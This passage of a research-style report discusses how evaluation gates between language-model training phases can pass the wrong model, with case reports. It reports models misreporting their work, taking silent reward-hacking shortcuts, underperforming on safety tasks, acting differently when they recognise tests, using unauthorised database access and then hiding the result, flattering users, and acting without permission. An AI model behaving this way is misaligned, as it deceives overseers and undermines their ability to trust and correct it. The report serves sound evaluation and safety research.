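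These results mostly show that the models are unreliable, not that they learned only the test. The top 12 models' scores on the original questions and the variants differed by at most 4.5 points, whereas models that had learned particular wordings should have done much better on one version than on the others. The researchers also wrote the original questions themselves, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development.

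About 8% of the wrong answers do point to learned patterns. In these, the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, when a key condition in a well-known riddle was changed, the model still gave the answer to the original. Another language model classified the errors, so the figure is approximate.

The experiment also shows how much a result can depend on a single wording. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three variants were wrong. A test that used only one of those three would have made the task look almost solved.

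### What a consistency requirement does to the threshold

A developer who adds a consistency requirement has to recalculate the pass threshold. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting m answers in a row right is p^m.

| Accuracy on single questions | All four versions right | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 52% | 7% |
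| 90% | 66% | 19% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% |
| 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% |

If the company kept its 85% threshold but counted a question only when the checkpoint answered all four versions correctly, it would in effect require 96% accuracy on single questions, or 99% if it counted 16 independent answers. A checkpoint that comfortably passed under the old rule would almost never pass under the new one. To keep the original standard with four versions, the company would need to lower the threshold to about 52%, before adding the allowance for noise.

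A model's errors are not independent, because it often fails the same question every time. The top five models in *Humanity's First Exam* averaged 96.9% on single tries. Sixteen independent answers at that accuracy would all be right 60% of the time. If repeated tries always gave the same result and only the versions of a question were independent, the figure would be 88%. The measured average was 86%, so most of the drop for these models came from changing the question rather than repeating it. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always failed and half to questions that it sometimes got right.

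The company could therefore start with the formula for four versions and adjust the threshold after testing a few checkpoints it knows are ready. To distinguish 90% accuracy from 85% with 5% error rates, it would need about 143 families and a pass threshold of about 59%. That is 572 questions, compared with about 470 in an ordinary test, but the company would have to think of only 143 different problems.

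A consistency requirement also magnifies rare faults. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in only 1.6% of tries, but these refusals lowered its strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Errors in the answer key have the same effect. If 2% of the company's questions have wrong official answers, spread at random, about 8% of the families will be impossible to pass honestly.

### Rewarding a visible sign of the skill

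Some skills are hard to score directly, so a developer may reward something that usually accompanies them. For example, a model that works honestly tends to write reasoning that doesn't mention shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training signal affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

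According to the main results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

By a rough estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled, although a developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model took about 11 silently and mentioned 89. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end, of which the model took about 46 silently and mentioned 80. The number it mentioned had fallen by only about 10%.

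In a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the training signal, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, but it comes from only one comparison between small runs.

Reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't directly reward or penalize its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original word probabilities. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This matters for the no-regression condition because a developer might add the same penalty to limit forgetting.

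A model's own report of success is also unreliable. According to Phan, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples in OpenAI's published tests, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score highly through actions the designers did not intend. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, and reinforcement learning on reasoning substantially raised the rate. A check that doesn't depend on the model's account of its work is therefore especially important at the gate after this kind of training.

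A tester can expose the problem by measuring the outcome separately from the sign. In one task in *why do models task game*, a model must make a dashboard's charts appear in under 150 milliseconds and is given a benchmark script. A tester could time the finished dashboard in an ordinary browser instead. The company could also replace a forged document with an accurate one and leave the rest of the question unchanged. A checkpoint that compares sources should then stop reporting a conflict, while one that has learned only the sentence reporting one will probably keep writing it. The limit on wrongful refusals already catches the crudest cases, but these matched pairs also show whether the reported conflict depends on the documents' contents.

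Checks of the final result can still miss a faulty method. Phan describes an experiment by Waqas and colleagues in which AI agents followed misleading assertions 20% to 47% of the time and still passed tests of task accuracy. The agents carried out unnecessary or unsafe operations but reached the correct result. For a model that uses tools, the company would also need to examine the record of the model's actions.

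### Behaving differently when a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Phan summarises the rates in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, from April 2026:

- Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in 29% of the transcripts from an audit of its behaviour. Some of this awareness appeared only in the model's internal activity and not in its written reasoning.
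- OpenAI reported a general rate of 22% for GPT-5.5, compared with 12% to 17% for earlier GPT models. On a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, the testing organisation Apollo Research measured 52%. In a matched version that gave the model no reason to underperform, the rate was zero.
- Apollo found a higher rate in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before.

The rates can't be compared directly, because the tests and the methods of detecting awareness differed. A model that recognises a test may also behave as it would elsewhere. But recognition can affect an answer, as an example in Phan's summary shows. Claude Mythos Preview found the correct result through unauthorised access to a database, then submitted a less precise one because a near-perfect answer "would look suspicious".

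A developer can calculate how much recognition might distort a score. Let S be the measured score, r the share of questions on which the model recognises the test, a its score on those and b its score on the rest. Then

S = r · a + (1 − r) · b, so b = (S − r · a) / (1 − r)

Suppose a checkpoint scores 52% on forged documents and recognises the test 29% of the time. In the worst case, it gets every recognised question right, and its accuracy on the rest is (0.52 − 0.29) / 0.71, or about 32%. It would pass the company's 50% floor but fall far below it in ordinary use. If a checkpoint declines 95% of dangerous requests on a test and recognises the test equally often, the same calculation gives 93%. That difference is smaller but still serious when a single failure could do harm. Both estimates are too high if the tester misses some cases in which the checkpoint recognised the test.

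The calculation gives only a limit. To find out whether behaviour changes, the company could give the model each task twice, once in the usual test format and once with the untidy files and incomplete instructions of an ordinary request. If a checkpoint's results differ on 10% of 500 such pairs, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points would be hard to attribute to chance. The subject of a task can matter too. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

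Matched pairs also have a weakness, because a model might recognise both versions as tests. Researchers can look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did, but they need access to that activity and a reliable way to interpret it. The company training the model has the access but may not have the expertise.

### Phan's proposed training phase

The same problems arise when a developer tries to teach a model to handle conflicting sources. In March 2026, Phan proposed a training phase for this, to follow the usual training on text, examples and rewards. It aims to make the model's confidence match the evidence, even when sources disagree or some are deceptive. The proposal is untested, and Phan states that no prototype exists.

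It has three parts, though Phan describes the last as the setting for the other two and not as a separate mechanism:

- **Random external checks.** During training, software compares a small share of the model's answers with trusted references. Phan suggests 1% to 5%, varying unpredictably. The comparison has to use the references directly, because a second model trained to imitate them could be fooled in the same way as any other judge.
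- **Rewards for noticing conflict.** When trusted sources agree, the model earns reward for accuracy and suitable confidence. When they disagree, it earns reward for reporting the disagreement, whichever side it finds more convincing. When the evidence settles nothing, it earns reward for declining to give a definite answer.
- **Adversarial information.** The model practises on material that includes prominent falsehoods, genuine disputes and manipulative wording. The trusted references remain separate, so that the software doesn't grade the model against the same deceptive material.

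Phan bases the random checks on fields such as tax enforcement, where the US authorities audit between 0.2% and 2.9% of individual returns, depending on income. In one study that Phan cites, audited taxpayers paid more tax for at least 14 years afterwards. Taxpayers know they may be audited and change their behaviour to avoid trouble, but Phan acknowledges that a model in training would respond only to the rewards it receives.

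This difference could make rare checks less effective. Suppose the ordinary judge gives a confident answer g more points than a cautious one. If the software checks a share v of answers, and a share w of the confident answers are wrong, caution earns more on average only if the penalty L for a confident error satisfies

v · w · L > g

If 40% of the confident answers are wrong, the penalty must exceed 50 times the judge's bonus at a 5% checking rate, and 250 times at 1%. Penalties that large and rare would make the training signal erratic. Phan suggests that the ordinary reward would probably also have to favour well-calibrated answers, perhaps through a second model that predicts where sources conflict, but recognises that the trained model might learn to exploit this too.

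Phan worries most that a model may learn to appear calibrated without becoming so, and calls this the verification proxy trap. If training rewards expressions of doubt about disputed topics, a model can earn the reward by memorising which topics are disputed. An outsider could also exploit this training by flooding the web with false claims about a settled fact, so that the model begins to express doubt about it. Phan proposes counting disagreement only among sources of known quality, but doesn't work out how to judge that quality on a large scale.

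The reverse collision test is the proposed way to detect the trap. It gives the model decisive new evidence on a topic that was disputed during training and checks whether the model's doubt disappears. In Phan's example, studies disagree about whether the liver or the kidneys process a fictional drug called ZR-7. A later study settles the question by showing that the liver breaks the drug down and the kidneys remove what is left. A calibrated model gives this answer with confidence. A model that has learned to associate the topic with doubt still describes a dispute, and a model that has only partly updated cites the new study but hedges more than it should.

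The test needs to include, as controls, topics that were never disputed and topics that are still disputed. Without these controls, a model that had become confident about everything would pass.

| What the model has learned | Dispute now settled | Never disputed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To follow the evidence | Confident | Confident | Uncertain |
| Which topics call for doubt | Uncertain | Confident | Uncertain |
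| To hedge on everything | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| To sound confident on everything | Confident | Confident | Confident |

A model that has learned only which topics call for doubt would behave correctly in two of the three groups and average 67%. The company would therefore need to set a separate minimum score for each group, as it does for each kind of forged document.

Fictional topics make the result easier to interpret. With a real dispute, a model might remain doubtful only because its training data predate the resolution. The tester also has to repeat each question, because a model may fail on only some tries. In Phan's example, a model is calibrated on 80% of its tries and confidently wrong on the other 20%. Two tries would miss the fault 64% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it would take 14.

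Phan sets no pass threshold for entering or leaving the phase, so the proposal isn't a gate, but it does state what results would count against the whole approach. The phase fails if it doesn't improve calibration on disputed questions compared with an otherwise identical model that skipped it, if the reverse collision test shows that the model's doubt depends on the topic and not the evidence, or if the improvement disappears outside training. A developer could turn these into gate conditions by adding minimum scores and regression margins, but would first need results from a trained model to set those numbers.

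There is some evidence that training can improve calibration where answers are easy to check. Phan describes a 2025 study by Bani-Harouni and colleagues that rewarded models for matching their confidence to their accuracy on trivia questions. On medical questions, which were not part of that training, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. The models were small and every question had a known answer, so the result is weaker evidence that training would improve calibration on real disputes.

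### What the remedies cost and what they miss

Every remedy blocks some of the four routes and leaves others open, so the company has to choose a combination.

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions, replaced regularly | Writing and checking new questions of equal difficulty | The model learns the format or a visible sign, or recognises the test |
| Reworded variants | Checking that each variant tests the same skill | The model learns a visible sign or recognises the test |
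| Unseen kinds of task | Building new tests, and holding back some models that are ready | The same judge rewards the same visible sign |
| Checks of outcomes | Working software, trusted records or expert reviewers | The model has memorised the answer, or reaches it by an unsafe method |
| Varied framing | Realistic material and several versions of each task | Leaked answers help in every version, or the model recognises them all |
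| A final test never used in development | A set of questions that works only once | The model exploits features that the final test shares with the weekly one |

**Hidden questions.** Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept 432 private. A growing gap between public and private scores would suggest that the public questions had leaked. With sets of this size and an accuracy near 85%, the standard error of the gap is at least 3.8 points, so a tester could detect only a large leak. The researchers chose the public questions partly for how well they separate strong models from weak ones, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. A tester should therefore look for a change in the gap over time, not a gap of zero.

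A hidden question becomes less secure each time the company uses it. The company can slow this by reporting only whether a checkpoint passed, but it still has to replace old questions. Hidden answer keys can also contain errors that outsiders can't report. If 16% of the official answers were wrong, as in the physics review, even a checkpoint that answered every question correctly would usually fail an 85% threshold.

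**Reworded variants.** Making sure that variants are fair is harder than writing them. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 complete families. They removed 64 because too few people could solve the original question, and another 115 after an audit found unclear wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. That left 43% of the families. At that rate, the company would have to draft about 330 families to get the 143 it needs. Its questions may be easier to vary than puzzles with pictures, but it should still expect to discard many families.

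**Unseen kinds of task** give the strongest evidence of a general skill, because the model has had no chance to practise the format. The company could test whether a checkpoint that learned from manuals and official statistics can also take answers from medical notes or court records. But a low score may only mean that the checkpoint lacks medical or legal vocabulary, which the first phase was never meant to teach, so the threshold should be lower than for familiar documents. Comparing the score with the baseline is more informative. If the score on familiar documents has risen by 20 points and the score on court records hasn't changed, the checkpoint has probably learned a narrow skill.

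Checking outcomes may cost little where software can verify the result. The company already knows which of its documents are forged, so it can grade the final answer and ignore how careful the reasoning sounds. In fields without a clear right answer, it would have to pay experts, who can check only a sample. The experts should first see the answers without the model's explanation, because the explanation is one of the visible signs of skill that training may have distorted.

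**Varied framing.** Real requests are the most convincing test material, but the company needs permission to use them and has to remove personal information. Artificial requests avoid both requirements but are easier for a model to recognise as tests. The company should treat a large difference in scores between framings as a reason to hold the checkpoint, even if the average is above the threshold, because it can't know which framing later phases or users' requests will resemble.

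The company has already set aside 500 questions for a final test, which a checkpoint takes only once, after passing a weekly check. If these questions have the same writers and layout as the weekly ones, they protect against leaks and repeated testing, but a model could still pass by learning the format. Including some reworded questions, unseen kinds of task and realistic requests would cover more of the ways a model can pass without learning the skill, and would avoid a separate test for each.

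The company can save money by running the expensive checks only on checkpoints that have passed the rest of the gate. Each added check raises the chance of wrongly holding a checkpoint, so it makes sense to reserve a hold for large gaps. The response to a large gap depends on its cause. If questions leaked, the company should retire them and test the same checkpoint on new ones. If the model learned a format or a rewarded sign instead of the skill, the company has to change the training, because more practice on the same material would strengthen the habit.

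## Case reports: gates that passed the wrong model

Published case reports can show how a gate passes the wrong model, but not how often this happens, because some failures go unnoticed and developers don't publish all the others. Only the first case below involves a gate that decided when training became harder. Most of the others involve choosing a checkpoint, a training recipe or a release, but the same mistakes can affect a gate between phases.

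### A robot that passed without lifting its foot

The simulated humanoid in *Beyond Reward Hacking* had to learn to stand on one leg and lift the other. A reference motion gave the target angle of each joint at each moment. Training began with a smaller version of the movement, and a gate increased its size whenever the humanoid's average error was below 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees.

The gate enlarged the movement seven times in a row, although the robot had not learned to lift its foot. The logged error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, but the hip that should have raised the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees). A rule against falling didn't help, because a robot can avoid falling by keeping both feet on the ground.

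The fault lay in the average, which for J joints and T time steps is

ē = (sum of all errors) / (J · T)

Suppose one joint misses its target by e\* during a share ρ of the movement, and every other error is at most ε. The large miss adds ρ · T · e\* to the sum. The other errors add at most J · T · ε, since there are fewer than J · T of them. Dividing by J · T gives

ē ≤ ρ · e\* / J + ε

A gate with threshold τ therefore accepts every miss smaller than J(τ − ε)/ρ. With ten joints, a threshold of 0.25 radians and a miss that lasts for 30% of the movement, this limit is 8.3 radians if the other joints are perfect and 6.7 radians if they are off by up to 0.05. Both limits exceed a full turn (6.3 radians), so the gate would accept any miss that a hip can physically make. The actual miss added only about 0.03 radians to the average error.

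A lower threshold for average error would not have solved the problem, because a robot whose joints were all off by 0.065 radians (less than 4 degrees) would have the same average and might lift its foot well. The better measure is the largest error at any moment among the joints the movement uses. For the robot in this case, that error was 1.03 radians, so it would have failed a 0.25-radian threshold by a factor of four.

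*Beyond Reward Hacking* combines this with a direct test of the outcome. The lifted foot must reach a minimum height and carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the movement. The force limit matters because height alone gave a false result. During training, the software adds random noise to the robot's movements so that it tries new ones. This noise tipped the foot onto its toe, so the height measure read 61% to 69% of its target even though the foot still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. Without the noise, the robot didn't lift the foot at all, so a gate should test the robot with the noise switched off.

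Counting refusals would have exposed the problem earlier. The software allowed one increase about every 42 training iterations, and the seven increases came 41 to 44 iterations apart, so training would have gone the same way without a gate. Zero refusals don't prove that a gate is faulty, since the robot might have been ready each time, and a gate that refused a third of all checks would still pass seven in a row about 6% of the time. But a developer who sees no refusals should test the gate on a model that ought to fail, such as the damaged classifier that SIFT's gate blocked.

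### Thresholds and targets that no robot could reach

The reference motion was also physically impossible. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that followed the motion exactly would have toppled. Seven changes to the rewards and training methods failed to produce a lift. Tilting the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of where it needed to be. The lifted foot then stayed off the ground for the whole movement when the software replayed the reference without any learned control.

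Replaying the reference before training also helps to check a threshold. If the replay reaches the threshold, at least one way of controlling the robot can pass; otherwise, the threshold may be out of reach. One threshold required the foot to be in the air for 50% of each swing. The replay fell short of this at the earlier, half-size stage but reached about 59% at full size, so the threshold should have risen with the size of the movement.

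The company in the example could do the same by giving its test questions and documents to people or to a strong model. If they can't reach 85%, it should look for unanswerable questions and errors in the answer key before it blames a checkpoint.

### Lost difficulty levels and misleading scores

The project's software also failed to save the difficulty level when it saved the robot's controller at the end of each stage. A walking exercise that had reached 1.7 metres per second restarted at 1.0 in the next stage, and the gate did not raise the speed for another 2,000 iterations. The terrain became easier too, falling from level 5.6 to 3.5. The robot therefore stopped practising its hardest tasks, and its scores before and after the change were no longer comparable.

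Saving the difficulty level with the checkpoint and comparing stages on a fixed set of tasks fixes this problem. If the company's second phase had reached 30% forged documents and restarted at 10%, a rise in accuracy would be weak evidence that the model had improved.

In another experiment, a gate that used only the usual scores, reward and fall rate, would have chosen the worse version of a robot. Without a penalty for twisting its waist, the robot kept its waist turned to the 45-degree limit at every step. This version still earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%).

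These results come from one simulated robot and one training seed, so another robot might fail differently. But the bound on the average is simple arithmetic and holds for any gate that averages errors.

### A search agent whose small test misled

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching an encyclopaedia, and at first chose between checkpoints using about 36 questions from each of several question sets. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a trivia set and 41.7% on a set of real search queries, but 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions from each. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking, though the best version of the agent stayed first.

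The 95% margin of error is about 16 points in either direction with 36 questions and about 4 points with 500. Suppose two checkpoints have true accuracies of 50% and 55%, and their errors are independent. The weaker one will score higher about 29% of the time on 36 questions and about 5% of the time on 500.

Verma later tested the agent again, also with 500 questions from each set, and its average score was about 23.1% instead of 30.8%. That difference is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. Verma lists several possible causes, including a different method of extracting answers and a change in the search system, but had not resolved the discrepancy. A gate with a threshold of 27% would have passed the agent on one test and held it on the other. The company therefore needs to keep the number of questions, the scoring software and other test conditions the same.

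### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

The search agent's training reward was the sum of points for correct answers, using evidence, avoiding unnecessary searches and following the required format. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to earn the other points without getting the answer right.

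At step 1,302, training collapsed and the answers became very long. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse came back. The solution was to change how the reward combined its parts:

reward = F + F · σ(F) · (points for other behaviour)

Here F measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over this range. A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for good behaviour, while a perfect answer earns 73% of the other points.

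This is a rule for training, not for deciding when a phase should end, but the same error can affect a gate. If the gate had used the summed reward as its score, the checkpoint at step 1,000 would have ranked above a more accurate one from step 500. A gate therefore needs an accuracy test that training doesn't reward directly.

### Verma's promotion table

Verma turned these lessons into a table of conditions for promoting a checkpoint to final model:

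| Check | Requirement | If the checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a held-out test | Beats the starting model by more than chance variation | Hold |
| Size of the test | At least 500 questions, more for small gains | Test again |
| Comparison with the starting model | Same test and same software | Hold |
| Entropy of word choices | Above a floor for this kind of model and task | Run further regression tests |
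| Variation in reward between attempts | Has not collapsed | Hold |
| Distance from the starting model | Below a ceiling based on stable runs | Hold if a higher score comes with a large drift |
| Badly formatted output | No more than about 5% | Hold |

Most of the table would also suit a gate between phases, but it has no requirement for adversarial content and includes wider regression tests only when entropy is low. To get its three-part gate, the company would have to add an adversarial content requirement and make the wider regression tests mandatory at any entropy.

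The table blocks a checkpoint with low entropy only if its attempts also earn nearly identical rewards and its held-out score has stopped rising. Low entropy alone isn't enough because a model becomes more certain of its next word both when it has found a good method and when it has stopped exploring. Verma saw entropy fall in some runs while held-out accuracy was still improving.

Verma chooses both the measure and the thresholds before a run. In a comparison of four methods for stabilizing training, COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40. GSPO reached the highest training reward over 100 steps, a measure on which COMBO came fourth. COMBO had not completed the 100 steps, so the two measures did not cover the same amount of training. A team that chose the measure afterwards could have picked either method as the best.

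To apply the requirement to beat chance variation, the company mainly needs enough test questions, because a gate judges one existing checkpoint. It would need repeated training runs only to find out whether the same method would work again. Verma calculates how many complete runs it takes to show that a method works. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, reliably detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method, and a 2-point gain takes nearly 100.

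### A leader at ten minutes that finished third

In *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, Chavarro Polania (2026) tested 12 recipes for training small language models. All 12 had 5 minutes and then 10 minutes of training. The best nine had another 10-minute run, four went on to an hour, and three to 12 hours. Each stage ran on two different machines. The table shows average prediction error in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

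| Recipe | Parameters | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow eight-layer model | 33.0 million | 1.111 | 1.007 | 0.965 |
| Reference from an earlier study | 50.3 million | 1.123 | 0.988 | 0.932 |
| Winner of an earlier search | 39.8 million | 1.129 | 1.004 | 0.951 |
| Six-layer model | 26.3 million | 1.122 | 1.026 | Not run |

The narrow model led after 10 minutes but came last of the three that trained for 12 hours. The reference was only fourth at 10 minutes, but it advanced because the rules reserved places for it and the earlier winner regardless of score. A gate that advanced only the leader would have dropped the recipe that did best after 12 hours.

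Chavarro Polania had also set the conditions for continuing beyond 12 hours. The narrow model's average error had to be within 0.020 of the reference's, and it was 0.033 higher. The earlier winner had to be within 0.010 on both machines and with both seeds, and its largest gap was 0.023. Neither qualified, so the study ended there. The 12-hour stage took 144 hours of computing time, compared with the 432 needed to run all nine recipes that long. But nobody knows whether one of the six dropped recipes would have won.

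Longer training may not be the only reason the order changed. Each stage used new random seeds, and the 10-minute rankings varied between machines and seeds. The results at one hour and at 12 hours are also ordered exactly by model size. In a fixed time, a small model can process more text, which may help it early on, while a large model can make better use of a long run.

The study selected recipes, not checkpoints about to move to a new kind of training. The company would face a similar choice if it trained several versions on honest documents and could continue with only some of them. Advancing one or two others along with the top-ranked version would show whether the gate's ranking predicts how well each version learns from forged documents.

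### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automatic test results, which covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured some faults in the model's own behaviour, such as deception, but mostly to track progress.

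Some expert testers noticed before release that the model "felt" slightly off. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. The company chose the positive results over the testers' doubts and released the update.

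Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

This was a release gate, but a gate between training phases could have several of the same weaknesses. OpenAI had combined changes that each looked useful alone, and it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If the company in the example changes its documents, rewards and training settings at once, it has to test the combined checkpoint, even if each change has already passed.

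The user trial was also a poor check on this fault. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well in both training and the trial. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

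The testers' doubts are harder to handle, because a gate with fixed thresholds can't account for a vague feeling that something is wrong. The company could let any tester delay a checkpoint for a few days while colleagues turn the concern into a set of questions. For example, if a tester thinks a checkpoint drops correct answers too easily, they could repeat each question with a note that the user disagrees with the right answer, and count how often the checkpoint changes its answer. They should also put the same questions to the baseline to see whether the problem is new.

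### Later cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026, Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool, although the cause was a change to the product, not to the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of tests before release had shown no regression. After users complained, Anthropic removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

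A developer who runs many extra tests will sometimes find a drop by chance, but the same drop is less likely to appear in two models by chance. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions.

Another fault in Claude Code affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. When the user resumed such a session, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the model became forgetful and repeated itself. The change that caused the fault had passed code reviews, automatic tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. More tests in fresh sessions would not have found it. A gate can miss the same kind of fault if every question starts a new conversation but the next phase trains the model on long ones.

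Users exposed all of these faults within weeks. A checkpoint between training phases has no users, so a fault can stay hidden while later training builds on it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, with no drop in test scores to draw attention to the habit. Gizmodo reports that one reward signal had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too.

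OpenAI's release process did stop GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy but had regressed in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a release. In this case, an improvement in one area did not make up for a loss of safe behaviour, though a single hold can't show how many other faults the process misses.

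### How the causes differ

These cases have four main causes, and a larger test of the same kind would fix only one of them.

| Cause | Examples | Would more of the same questions help? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The robot's leg lift, the search agent's reward | No | A separate minimum for each part, or a limit on the worst error |
| Small samples | The search agent's 36-question tests | Yes | A test large enough for the difference that matters |
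| Short horizons | The ten-minute leader, GPT-4o's short-term feedback | No | Results from later training or longer use |
| A missing test | GPT-4o's sycophancy, Claude Code's idle sessions | No | Wider tests, and a way to act on testers' doubts |

Averaging usually takes the least work to detect, because the detailed results already exist. The robot's software had to calculate the error of every joint before it could average them. A developer can also work out before training whether a test is too small. A short horizon takes longer to discover, since someone has to continue training or using the model. A missing test is the hardest to find from the gate's own results, because every score can be accurate even if none of them measures the fault.

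To learn how often its own gate fails, the company would have to record every decision and check later whether the model had the required skill. If 2 of 40 passes were false, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 1% to 17%. To count false holds as well, it would have to advance a few failing checkpoints on purpose.
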